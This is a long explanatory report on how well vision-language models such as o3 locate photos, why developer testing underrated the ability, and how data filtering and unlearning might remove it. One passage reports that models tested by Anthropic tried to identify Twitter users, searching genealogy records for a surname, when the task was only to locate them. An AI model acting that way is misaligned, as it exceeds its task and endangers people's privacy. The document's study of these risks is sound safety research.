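Many people suspected a trick. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, commenters thought that o3 might have read hidden metadata, remembered where Piper lived from earlier conversations or traced her internet address. The suspicion about memory was reasonable, since Willison found that he had to turn off ChatGPT's memory features to stop it from using information from his previous conversations.

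Metadata is a less convincing explanation. In *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, Willison reports an experiment by Sam Patterson, who ranks just below GeoGuessr's top division. o3 guessed closer than Patterson in only two of five rounds but narrowly won on total score. Patterson also gave o3 images with false GPS data and reminded it to read the data. It rejected the coordinates because they pointed to suburban Bangkok, while the photo showed a coffee-growing region in the Andes.

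Five rounds are too few to rank o3 against Patterson. A test on private photos would also be more relevant to stalking than a game would. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such study, in which researchers collected 50 highly private selfies from the internet and found that o3 located them far more accurately than non-experts did. OpenAI could have assembled a test of that size before release.

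### Whether the prompt made the difference

Testers can also underrate an ability before release if they don't find the prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance, a problem known as poor elicitation. Piper's success seemed to show how much a better prompt could help. Whenever o3 got a photo wrong, she asked it how it could have avoided the mistake and added the answer to her prompt. The prompt grew very long, and she said it significantly improved the results.

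Goedecke tested this on 200 photos from Wikimedia Commons, a British and Irish photo archive, and the nature site iNaturalist. He ran o3 once with a short prompt and once with Piper's, and then ran two newer OpenAI models with the short prompt.

| Model and prompt | Median error | Mean error | Within 25 km | Within 100 km | Within 500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, short prompt | 83.2 km | 440.7 km | 58 | 109 | 176 |
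| o3, Piper's prompt | 102.3 km | 481.9 km | 59 | 99 | 172 |
| GPT-5.4, short prompt | 163.3 km | 638.9 km | 26 | 74 | 148 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 156.5 km | 645.9 km | 39 | 77 | 161 |

The last three columns count photos out of 200. With Piper's prompt, the model located one more photo to within 25 km and ten fewer to within 100 km. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, each difference has a margin of error of about nine or ten percentage points. So the experiment doesn't show that the long prompt hurt accuracy, though the medians might suggest it did. A small benefit is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

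The photos were all public, so o3 may have seen some of them in training. Goedecke replies that the models would have done better if they had learned the locations along with the photos, and that the comparison between prompts is informative either way. The second point is convincing because both prompts were tested on the same photos.

He attributes the prompt's reputation to the way Piper built it. If a model is already good at a task, it will still be good with an elaborate prompt, and the user will credit the prompt. Asking the model for advice on the prompt makes this mistake more likely, because models readily produce made-up accounts of their own reasoning and agree that a change helped.

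A tester would therefore have found o3's ability without a clever prompt, by sending it a few hundred ordinary photos with an ordinary question and measuring how far its guesses were from the true locations. The prompt can matter more for other models. Liu and colleagues more than doubled the share of photos that their fine-tuned model placed within 1 km by changing only the prompt. The difference is probably because o3 reasons at length without being told to, so instructions to look for clues add little.

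### City-level scores and missing tools

Coarse scoring is the best-supported explanation for the GPT-4V result. Suppose two models each name the right city for 60% of photos. One always answers with the city centre, while the other finds the right street for 20% of the photos. A test that scores only the city gives both models 60%, although only the more precise one could help a stranger find someone's street. To detect the difference, testers have to record distance errors and report the share within 1 km as well as the typical error.

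Like OpenAI's testing, the outside benchmark *LLMGeo* (2024) measured location coarsely, grouping its photos by country. Country-level tests are a sensible way to compare models' general knowledge of the world, but they don't help much in judging whether a stalker could use a model to find someone.

OpenAI's conclusion also applied only to "the model alone". Someone trying to locate a photo can look closely at it, ask follow-up questions and check the answers on a map. Mendes and colleagues had annotators do much of this in 1,000 conversations with GPT-4V, which averaged about four exchanges each. The conversations were about stock photos chosen to resemble social-media posts. For a photo taken in Aschaffenburg, Germany, one annotator quoted the lettering on a lamp, "Schlappeseppel", and asked whether the place was historic. The lamp belonged to a brewery pub of that name. Once the model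 or the user has identified the pub, the user can look up its coordinates on any online map.

By 2025, the tools were built into the product. The system card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the models crop and transform images, search the web and run code while they reason. A test of what a model can infer from a photo without them no longer measures what a user of such a system can find out.

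The evidence that testing without tools hid the ability is weaker than the evidence about coarse scoring. Tools don't always help, as GPT-4o's trouble with Google Lens results showed. Goedecke's figures for o3 also suggest that a simple request was enough to reveal considerable skill.

### Refusals and outdated results

Developers also test whether a model refuses a request, which is different from testing whether it could carry it out. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify people in photos and reported steering its accuracy to 0%. These figures describe how the released model behaves, not how well it could match faces to names when it doesn't refuse. If a model refuses 98% of requests and is right on 60% of those it answers, its measured accuracy is 0.02 × 0.60, or 1.2%, even though its ability is unchanged.

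Testers can underrate a model's geolocation ability if they check only whether it refuses. This can't explain the GPT-4V result, because OpenAI did test what that model could do, but it is more plausible for later models. According to TBPN Digest, o3 located private homes but refused to confirm their addresses. A tester who only asked for an address would have recorded a refusal and might have concluded that the safeguard worked.

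Test results also go out of date. OpenAI's 2023 finding applied to GPT-4V, which answered without long reasoning and lacked o3's image tools, so it was no guide to o3 and the company needed to measure the skill again. OpenAI may have done so privately, even though users were the ones who drew attention to the skill. But if it did, its users evidently didn't know what to expect.

Ability can also fall from one model to the next. In Goedecke's test, GPT-5.4 placed 26 photos within 25 km, compared with 58 for o3, a gap too large to be chance. The gap between GPT-5.5 and o3 is smaller but probably real too. A developer that tested only its most advanced model, assuming every earlier one was weaker, would miss the decline.

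Outside testers' results can suddenly lose their value when a company withdraws the models they tested. GIJN reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed the option to choose older models, including o4-mini-high, which had done best in Bellingcat's tests. After complaints, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying users, but not the models that were best at geolocation.

### Predictable loss and unpredictable skills

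Developers need to test new models partly because they often can't predict what the models will be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) explains why. As developers train larger models on more data, the average loss falls predictably, but the specific abilities that come with a given loss are much harder to foresee. The paper argues that predictable general progress encourages rapid development, even though it is difficult to anticipate what will happen after release.

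A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how geolocation can improve without a visible change in the loss. Suppose that one in 10,000 words in the training data is a place name that a model could infer from an accompanying photo. If the model learns to do this, its loss on each of those words might fall by 3 nats, about as much as for "Portugal" in the earlier beach example. The average over all words then falls by

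3 / 10,000 = 0.0003 nats

If the average loss is around 2 nats per word, that is a change of 0.015%. Nobody would notice it on a training curve that also reflects what the model is learning about grammar, facts and arithmetic. The model could go from useless to excellent at locating photos while the curve still matched the developers' forecast.

*Charting New Territories* (2024), which examined GPT-4V's geographic abilities soon after the model's release, makes the related point that large models can do so many things that it's hard to know beforehand which tasks a particular one can perform.

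Unpredictability only partly excuses OpenAI for underrating this ability. Its researchers had noticed in 2021 that CLIP recognised places, and the company considered geolocation when it tested GPT-4V. It therefore knew to measure geolocation, even though it could not have forecast exactly how accurate o3 would be.

### What the safety frameworks covered

A safety framework is a company's policy on which risks it measures and which results should hold back a model. In its scorecard for o3-mini, released in early 2025, OpenAI rated the model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy (how far the model can act on its own), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or below.

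Privacy was not one of the categories, so a model that could find the exact address in any photo would have received the same ratings as one that couldn't identify the country. The company could still measure geolocation and publish the result, as it had for GPT-4V, but no geolocation score would have stopped a release. Nobody would expect a geolocation test in o3-mini's own results, because that model took only text.

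This probably affected how much effort went into the measurement. If a result can delay a launch, the company has to make sure its test is sensitive enough and repeat it for each new model. It has less reason to do so if the result will only fill a paragraph in a system card. This is an inference from incentives, however, and the framework can't explain why the 2023 test stopped at the city level.

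The scorecard dates from the months before o3's release, and companies revise their frameworks, so it is evidence only about the rules of that period. The emphasis on a few fields has lasted longer. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that cybersecurity and biological risk were among the best-studied risks from AI misuse, as background to its own tests of targeting and conventional weapons.

### The developers' side

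Developers can reasonably argue that testers have limited time, and that a more detailed geolocation test would have taken some of it from other work. Before releasing GPT-4V, OpenAI also had to examine medical advice, drug synthesis, stereotyping, disinformation, hate symbols, CAPTCHAs and attempts to bypass safeguards with text hidden in images. Some of these carried more immediate dangers, because GPT-4V gave inaccurate medical interpretations and misidentified dangerous chemicals, and people might have acted on them.

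A single case of misuse also does less harm. A stalker who finds an address may injure or kill someone, but a biological weapon could kill thousands. It makes sense to put the strictest rules where one failure would be catastrophic, but a system that judges risks by the worst single event misses smaller harms, however large their total. That total matters for photo geolocation because it is cheap enough for many people to use.

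A further defence is that people could already locate photos by other means. In 2025, Bellingcat compared 20 language models with Google Lens on 25 travel photos. According to The Map Room's summary, *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Lens and the rest did worse. For photos like these, releasing a VLM added only modestly to what a determined person could do with a free search tool.

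But the comparison with purpose-built systems is less favourable to the developers. Haas and colleagues never released PIGEON's parameters, and Graylark closed GeoSpy to the public. Because access to both tools is restricted, their existence is poor evidence that an unrestricted model adds nothing.

Anthropic offers another reason to look beyond accuracy. It argues that people are often protected from targeting by the time an analyst would need, rather than by secrecy, because much of the necessary information is already online. In one of its tests, models had to link simulated social-media accounts belonging to the same person and classify the people behind them. A typical case contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished the whole assessment in about 11 minutes.

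A GeoGuessr champion may be as accurate as the best model, but a stalker can't ask a champion to examine every picture a woman has posted. A test that only compares a model's accuracy with that of human experts will therefore miss much of what changes when anyone can use the skill on as many photos as they like.

### Testing since 2025

Outside testing has since become better organised. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, funded a project called PRIV-LOC on the privacy risks of geolocation with VLMs. One of the project's reports, Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, lists the University of Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology among those involved. The report includes covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and profiling among the immediate risks, and warns that people may become less willing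 to speak or assemble freely.

In *The Privacy Paradox of Visual Place Recognition*, Grainge describes a project that uses varied datasets to examine when and why models succeed or fail, and that also develops ways to reduce harmful use. Knowing which kinds of photos a model can locate is more useful for judging privacy risks than knowing its average score, because someone deciding whether to post a picture needs to know about that kind of picture. Grainge and colleagues did this kind of work when they compared 25 VLMs. Its limitation is that outsiders can test a model only after its public release, unless developers grant them early access.

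Anthropic's tests of September 2026 corrected the main weakness of the 2023 tests by measuring distances instead of scoring by city. To check for memorisation in the test on Twitter posts, the company also gave the models only the pseudonyms of 185 users and asked where those users lived. No model did better than always guessing New York City, so the models had evidently not memorised the dataset.

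The tests still don't measure the most that someone using the models could achieve. The models located the photos without tools. When they searched for clues to where the Twitter users lived, a monitor blocked any query that contained a pseudonym or copied a Twitter user's words. Anthropic expects that unrestricted search, several rounds of work and permission to identify the Twitter users by name would make the models more accurate. It says it wants to be cautious about whether and how to test this.

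That caution reflects a real difficulty, because testers can only elicit a harmful skill thoroughly by building something close to the harmful tool and trying it on data about real people. Testers who stop short of this should present their results as a lower limit on the model's ability. OpenAI did mention the restriction in its sentence about "the model alone", but treated it as reassuring.

Anthropic also published the tests too late for them to serve as a warning. The results help explain the misuse of AI for surveillance and weapons development, but they appeared alongside a report on people already misusing it in those ways.

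### A routine search for side abilities

To find such skills earlier, a developer would have to look regularly for abilities it never set out to build. It would start by listing candidates, many of which it could draw from existing sources. One source is prompts from early users. More than a thousand of them tried GPT-4V for three months before its release, and OpenAI found that 20% of the prompts it sampled asked for general descriptions, including questions such as "where" or "who is this?" Its analysis of this traffic concentrated on identifying people, medical advice and CAPTCHAs. Other sources are published research and the hobbies and professions in which people are proud of a rare skill. GeoGuessr, for example, had offered photo geolocation as a competitive game since 2013.

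Each candidate skill then needs a cheap first test. Goedecke's test took about six hours of distracted work and cost $15, and GPT-5.5 did most of the building. At that rate, tests for 1,000 skills would cost $15,000 and take 6,000 hours, about three years of one person's working time. A large AI company could afford that, and repeating the tests on a new model would cost much less than building them.

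A small test can reliably detect only large changes. With 200 photos per model, a tester has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of photos placed within 1 km, at the 5% significance level. Having the same chance of detecting a rise from 23% to 27% would take about 1,800 photos per model. A first test should look for large changes and leave small ones to a larger follow-up.

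The follow-up is needed anyway to catch false alarms. If a developer tests 1,000 skills at the 5% significance level, about 50 will appear to have changed even if none has. The developer can repeat those tests with new examples and drop the skills where the change disappears.

For the skills that remain, the developer would have to find out how much a user could achieve in practice. For photo geolocation, this means testing the model on recent, unpublished photos of ordinary places, including the insides and surroundings of homes, from people who have agreed to take part. Testers should try a plain question, a few other prompts, and longer conversations with image tools and web search. They should also test a version of the model without refusal training, so that they don't mistake a refusal for inability. Useful comparisons are the previous model, Google Lens, an untrained person and an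 expert, along with the time and money each requires.

Testers should also read the transcripts. When Anthropic's staff did so for the Twitter test, they saw that models regularly tried to identify the users, although the task was only to locate them. In one case, a memorial post for a grandmother contained her surname, and both Mythos models searched surname or genealogy records for it. They found the right metropolitan area for the family but ended up 87 to 95 km from the user's home. Because that distance counts as a poor result, a tester who looked only at the scores would have had no reason to notice the behaviour.

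## Removing the ability by changing the training data

Data filtering means removing or editing training examples so that a model never learns a particular fact or skill. To prevent photo geolocation, a developer could start by deleting coordinates, which has almost no downside, and go as far as discarding whole classes of photos, which has large downsides.

### Coordinates and place names

Deleting GPS data would do little to remove the ability. Cameras store coordinates in a file's metadata, but models like CLIP learn from the pixels and the accompanying text, so coordinates matter only if someone has written them in that text. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* reports that, of 200,000 Flickr captions searched, only 17 contained a latitude or longitude, while 17,634 contained the name of a country. Removing the coordinates would harm no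 other skill, but it would leave the place names, the signs and the look of the buildings. The language model would also still learn where Lisbon is from ordinary text. The filter would mainly prevent deliberate training on photos paired with coordinates, which is how PIGEOTTO learned.

Stripping place names from captions would do much more. In the earlier example of four beach photos, it leaves four identical captions, "A beach", with the same embedding v. CLIP gives each a probability of ¼, so the correction to a photo's embedding is

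v − (¼v + ¼v + ¼v + ¼v) = 0

Training then doesn't reward CLIP for telling Portugal from Thailand, provided the captions are otherwise the same. If the Thai caption reads "Long-tail boats on a beach", training again rewards recognizing something typically Thai.

The filter also has to find the place names. Basu and colleagues tested several tools on 5,000 captions from LAION. An ordinary name tagger led to the right country for 57% of the captions that indicated one, while Gemini with a database of place names reached 93%. Some errors are hard to avoid because a word like "Buffalo" can mean a city or an animal.

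Suppose that 40 million captions in a training set name a place and the filter misses 7% of them. The model would still train on 2.8 million of them. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of examples, as Udandarao and colleagues found for other concepts, and each tenfold increase adds 10 percentage points, the filter would lower accuracy by only 11 or 12 points. The estimate is rough, partly because the missed names would not be a random sample.

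Filtering place names out of captions would noticeably weaken other skills. The model could no longer learn from captions to name Cologne Cathedral or Tower Bridge, and too broad a filter would also remove "Peking duck" and "Panama hat". The Qwen Team made an effort to add descriptions of landmarks to its training data, which this filter would undo.

### A tram without its city

Consider a photo with the caption "tram climbing a hill in Lisbon". After filtering, the caption reads "tram climbing a hill", but the pair can still teach a model a good deal:

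- The caption teaches what a tram and a steep street look like.
- The photo shows that small yellow trams go with tiled house fronts and patterned pavements.
- Any lettering on the tram and the shops links these sights to Portuguese.
- The page around the photo may mention Portugal, the river Tagus or the next day's trip to Sintra.

The model can still learn the missing place name from text without photos. Many articles describe the yellow trams that climb Lisbon's hills. A language model trained on them can answer "Lisbon" when the encoder detects a yellow tram on a steep, tiled street, even if no caption ever paired that sight with the city. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove Lisbon from the text as well, and the model could then no longer help someone plan a trip there.

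### Dropping photos and blurring signs

Filtering out geotagged photos would work poorly, because a model can learn just as much from an untagged photo of the same scene. Filtering out street-level photos makes more sense. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), which tests VLMs on Korean photos, hints that training on such photos helps models find exact locations. Some closed models were less accurate at the 1 km threshold on new photos that the researchers took in Seoul. Gemini's accuracy fell the most, which may mean that it was trained on Google Street View images. This evidence is weak, since the new photos may have been harder.

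A model trained without street-level photos would still learn about architecture and vegetation from holiday pictures. It would probably be worse at describing a junction to a blind user or explaining a foreign road sign.

Blurring signs in the training photos would remove one of the most useful clues to location, but it could also make the model worse at reading text in ordinary scenes. Teaching it to read from scanned documents might limit that damage, but the model may then also be able to read shop signs and work out the place from what it knows about the name or the language. Buildings and plants would also remain as clues. *SIGNPOST-Bench* erased text only from test photos, not training photos, so its results don't show how much accuracy would fall.

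### Training without captions

A more extreme filter removes all the text. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* comes close to testing this by comparing encoders that other researchers had trained on the same image collection. MetaCLIP learned to match the images with their captions. Without using the captions, DINO learned to produce consistent features for different views of an image, and MAE learned to fill in hidden patches. The paper tests each encoder by fitting a linear probe to predict the coordinates of landmark photos from its features.

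| Encoder | Parameters | Captions used | R² on landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP | 300 million | Yes | 0.70 |
| MetaCLIP | 600 million | Yes | 0.73 |
| DINO | 300 million | No | 0.26 |
| DINO | 1 billion | No | 0.39 |
| DINO | 7 billion | No | 0.56 |
| MAE | 300 million | No | 0.11 |
| MAE | 1 billion | No | 0.14 |

Captions clearly help, though the smaller DINO and MAE models also had much less training than MetaCLIP, which probably explains some of the gap. The largest DINO model learned to separate places to some extent from pictures alone. Its R² of 0.56 means a typical error of about 66% of the spread of the locations, compared with 55% for the smaller MetaCLIP model, so neither probe is nearly accurate enough to identify a street.

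An encoder trained without captions cannot name a place, but a small set of labelled photos can supply the names. The researchers trained several encoders further on about 2,800 landmark photos from 51 countries. DINOv2-giant, also trained without captions, then named the right country for 32% of the test photos, compared with 36% for the large version of CLIP. The test used only about 400 photos, so the difference could be due to chance. Removing captions may therefore take away the names of places but leave many of the visual distinctions that someone could later attach names to.

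### Filtering biology and medicine

Most of what researchers know about filtering out a dual-use ability comes from work on text models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering, and tested them with harmless questions on related topics.

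The stronger filter used a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 biology documents. It discarded any document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and cleared nearly half of them, so only 4.96% of that stage's documents were removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

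When the filtered models had to rate each answer to a question without seeing the alternatives, they scored about as well as chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not appear to drop. The researchers then trained them on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had withheld. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as models given safeguards after their initial training.

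Supplying the missing information in the prompt was easier. When given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well. A VLM with web search could similarly get missing facts about places by reading a sign and looking it up.

O'Brien and colleagues tested only text models, mostly with multiple-choice questions, and their models were weaker than other open models of similar size. They suspect that an attacker's main obstacle would be getting good training data, since creating the biology dataset and related material cost more than $200,000. This obstacle hardly exists for geolocation, because anyone can use the GPS-tagged photos in YFCC100M.

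Removing whole documents also discards much that is harmless. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens, which is like deleting "Lisbon" from a caption. They tried to prevent models with up to 1.8 billion parameters from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, they also replaced the tokens with a placeholder so the model could not read them.

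The second version worked better. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering slightly reduced knowledge of biology but had no visible effect on more distant subjects. The filtered models often gave fluent but nonsensical answers to medical questions. A filtered VLM might likewise name the wrong city with confidence, which would inconvenience an investigator and endanger anyone living at a wrongly identified address.

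### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Another approach is to let the model learn about places but control where it stores what it learns. Normally, every training example can change every parameter, and the gradient specifies how each parameter should change to reduce the loss. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method that multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask chosen according to the data. A mask value of 1 lets the change through and a value of 0 blocks it. A developer can direct what the model learns from certain data into one part of the network and later delete that part.

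Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, build on this with a method called GRAM. They add small modules to each layer, one for each restricted subject, alongside a large core that is always active. The output of such a layer is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the core, each Eᵢ is a module, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Text on a restricted subject always updates that subject's module but updates the core only some of the time. Ordinary text always updates the core. Sometimes a random module is also on, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

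The researchers compare each model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. Their "compute ratio" is the fraction of its training that the ordinary model needed to reach the same loss as the model being tested. In a test with children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on topics whose modules were on, and separate models trained on filtered data averaged 0.96. On one topic with its module off, "A Deadline or Time Limit", GRAM scored 0.61 and the model trained on filtered data scored 0.65.

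GRAM was also tested on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, using a model with 800 million parameters. It matched filtering at both keeping and removing these subjects, and was far better than filtering at removing them when only part of the data had labels. In a separate series of models with up to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering as size increased. GRAM also needs only one training run to produce versions with different abilities. But the test of whether an attacker could restore a removed subject used only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than the largest attack in *Deep Ignorance*.

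*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports similar advantages for a related method, Selective Gradient Masking. In tests that included removing biology learned from Wikipedia, the method balanced removing the target knowledge and preserving the rest better than filtering did, though it required some extra computing power. It also worked well when some labels were wrong, which would be useful for geolocation because no tagger finds every reference to a place.

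If a VLM is trained to predict captions word by word, the loss on "Lisbon" could, in principle, be used to update a removable module and the loss on "tram" to update the rest of the model. CLIP's contrastive loss is harder to divide this way because it scores the caption as a whole. None of these experiments involved images, so it is unknown whether a module would capture what Lisbon looks like or only its name.

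### Concentrated and scattered knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Photo geolocation doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is knowledge but the clues are scattered through a large part of the training data.

Removing geolocation would mean filtering far more data than in Roland and colleagues' dual-use experiment, where the four restricted subjects together made up 1% of the core data. More than 40% of the captions that Basu and colleagues examined gave a location, and a photo can show where it was taken even if its caption doesn't. Discarding every outdoor photo with a recognisable style of building or vegetation would leave a model with little information about what the world looks like.

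In the experiment with children's stories, even the models that had never seen a story from the "deadline" category predicted such stories as well as the ordinary model did after 65% of its training. Stories about deadlines share most of their language with other stories, so the models learned much of what they needed from those. Likewise, a model can learn about Portuguese roofs from photos that nobody would label as geographic. Rathi and Radford note that their own classifier, which identifies text containing medical knowledge, may miss other text that improves a model's medical skill.

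The analogy with biology works better for very precise locations. The web may contain thousands of pictures of Lisbon's trams but only a handful that connect a particular pub or block of flats with its address. Filtering out street names, small businesses and similar details, while keeping countries, cities and famous landmarks, might reduce the accuracy that a stalker needs without harming other skills too much. This is a more promising goal than removing all knowledge of places, though web search would again be its main weakness.

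### The experiment that would settle it

No published study seems to have filtered a model's training data to prevent photo geolocation, although one may exist among studies that filter image-text data for other reasons. Retraining on Conceptual Captions 3M would test the role of place names in captions, but it would not show how the other filters compare or what drawbacks they have.

A fuller experiment would train the same VLM from scratch several times, changing only the data. One copy would train on everything, others would each train with one kind of data removed (written coordinates, place names in captions, street-level photos or legible signs), and one would train with all four removed. Replacement photos would keep the amount of training equal. Another copy would train on captions missing as many randomly chosen words as the place-name filter removes, because heavy editing may harm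 a model whatever it removes. Researchers would also need to test the place-name filter with and without the same names in the text-only data, to measure how much the language model can make up for their absence from captions.

Besides asking each copy to name the location, the researchers should train it on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 photos with coordinates and measure the distance error each time. A model that has never seen the word "Portugal" can't answer "Portugal", however well its features distinguish Portuguese streets from Spanish ones. Separate tests of captioning, landmark recognition, sign reading and cultural knowledge would show how much each filter weakens those abilities.

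A small version would be affordable. Researchers could repeat OpenAI's experiment with 15 million YFCC100M photos, training one model with place names in the photos' text and one without. They could then train a classifier on each model's features to predict the country. Country211 has 21,100 test photos, so if the classifiers score around 20%, a difference of one percentage point would be unlikely to be chance.

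The number of photos needed to restore the ability would be the most informative result. If 1,000 were enough, almost anyone with access to the model's parameters could undo the filtering with a free dataset and a little computing time. If even 100,000 left the model much worse at geolocation than an unfiltered one, filtering would hinder casual misuse, but would be only a small obstacle for a company or an army.

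## Removing the ability from a trained model

Once a model has been trained, it is too late to filter its training data, so its developer would need unlearning, which means changing the model so that it loses a chosen piece of knowledge or skill and keeps the rest. Nobody seems to have published a study on unlearning photo geolocation. Researchers have mostly tried to remove VLMs' knowledge of particular people, facts or kinds of object, so one has to judge from those experiments whether the same methods would work on geolocation.

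### What to forget and what to keep

Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, set three goals. The model should lose what a "forget set" of examples contains, keep what a "retain set" contains, and stay as good as before at general tasks with images and text. An example consists of an image x, a question q and an answer y. Many methods train the model on a combined loss, which Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Words Before Pixels*, write in roughly this form:

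L(θ) = L_forget(D_f; θ, θ₀) + λ · L_retain(D_r; θ, θ₀)

D_f and D_r are the forget and retain sets, and θ₀ and θ are the model's original and changed parameters. The weight λ sets how much retention counts. If it is too small, the model loses more than it should, and if it is too large, the model hardly forgets anything. The loss has no separate term for general visual skill, so training protects that skill only as far as the retain examples exercise it.

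For geolocation, the forget set would pair photos with the question "Where was this taken?" and the correct coordinates or place names. The retain set would contain captions, transcribed signs, landmark names and answers to cultural questions. The two sets would have to share photos, because the model should still describe a street it can no longer locate. *Cross-Modal Attention Guided Unlearning in Vision-Language Models* (Bhaila, Komanduri and colleagues, 2025) used this arrangement with 400 invented people. For some of them, the model had to forget health and criminal records but still answer other questions about the same portraits.

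"This is the Eiffel Tower" is harder to classify than a medical question or a question about someone's job, because it names a landmark, which the model should be able to do, but also places the photo in Paris. In *MMUnlearner*, Huo, Yan and colleagues aim to erase a model's knowledge of what something looks like while keeping what the model knows about it from text. A model treated this way could explain when the tower was built and how tall it is, but couldn't recognise it in a picture. It would meet their definition of successful forgetting but fail tests of landmark recognition.

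*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a more practical dividing line. People label each photo with the precision that suits it: less specific than a country, a country or city, or the exact place. A public landmark such as the Eiffel Tower can get an exact answer, so it would go into the retain set. A private home can't, so the address of a flat opposite the tower would go into the forget set. But a photo taken from the flat's window may show the tower, and a model that can identify it would still reveal to a stranger which part of Paris the flat is in.

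*Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Lin et al., 2026) sets a stricter standard for forgetting. The model should respond to the examples it is meant to forget as if it had been trained from scratch without them. This standard makes sense for photos of one celebrity, but applying it to geolocation would require a model trained on filtered data, and it isn't clear which data to leave out.

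### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Ordinary training lowers the loss −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set instead:

θ ← θ + η · ∇ [ −ln p_θ(y | x, q) ]

Here ∇ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. Each step makes the right answer less likely. Since −ln p has no upper limit, the updates keep changing the parameters after the model has stopped giving the answer, and they can damage any other ability that uses them. A variant called gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set.

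Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows down as the model forgets. With r as the answer's current probability divided by its original one, the usual loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) · ln(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting. Lowering this loss changes the parameters in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies each step by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1. If β is 1 and the answer has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability, the multiplier is about 0.02 and the push nearly stops.

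Lin and colleagues compared 13 unlearning methods on a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters. They chose ten celebrities whom the model could usually recognise, then tried to make it forget three and remember the other seven. The table gives some of their results as percentages. "Not confirmed" means that the model did not answer yes when asked whether a photo showed the person. The last column is an average over four general benchmarks, including one on reading text in images.

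| Method | Forgotten people not named | Other people named | Forgotten people not confirmed | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 81.1 | 2.0 | 59.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 46.6 |
| Gradient difference | 100.0 | 1.6 | 75.0 | 52.6 |
| NPO | 99.7 | 4.7 | 99.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU | 54.0 | 40.6 | 23.3 | 59.4 |
| MMUnlearner | 100.0 | 86.9 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| HFRU | 99.7 | 99.1 | 96.0 | 60.5 |

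Gradient ascent made the model forget all ten people but lowered its score on the general benchmarks by 13 points. NPO did only a little better. Lin and colleagues also average forgetting and retention over three kinds of question. The untouched model scores 50.5 on this average, and the model after gradient ascent scores 50.0. This average therefore can't be used to distinguish a model that has forgotten almost nothing from one that has forgotten everyone.

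The results also depend heavily on how researchers run the methods. Jia and colleagues, the same five people, applied gradient ascent to the same model and collection of faces and measured almost no loss on the general benchmarks. NPO barely changed the model on a collection of photos and artwork of objects, where its rate of failing to name the target objects rose from 5% to 9.5%.

### Changing internal representations

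Other methods work on the numbers inside the model as well as, or instead of, its answers. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes a layer's activations on forget examples towards a fixed random direction and keeps those on retain examples where they were. In its standard form, the loss is

L_RMU = ‖h_θ(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h_θ(x_r) − h_θ₀(x_r)‖²

where h is the layer's activation, x_f and x_r are a forget and a retain example, u is the random direction, c sets its length, and α weighs retention. On the celebrities, RMU did little harm to the general benchmarks, but its effect on names varied with the wording. When Lin and colleagues rephrased the question, the model failed to name 98% of the forgotten people and could name only 4% of the others.

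MMUnlearner, a method from Huo and colleagues, trains only the parameters that matter most for the targeted visual knowledge. Afterward, the model could still name most of the other people, and its scores on the general benchmarks did not fall. But it still confirmed the identity of the people it was meant to forget 41% of the time.

Goh, Cap and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, act on the attention layers, where each token collects information from other tokens. The output of such a layer is O = PV. P sets how much each token takes from the others, and V, the "values", holds what it takes. SIEVE trains on the forget and retain sets in alternating phases, with the losses

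L_F = −λ_F · CE + λ_E · ‖V‖²

L_R = λ_R · CE + λ_P · ‖V − V₀‖²

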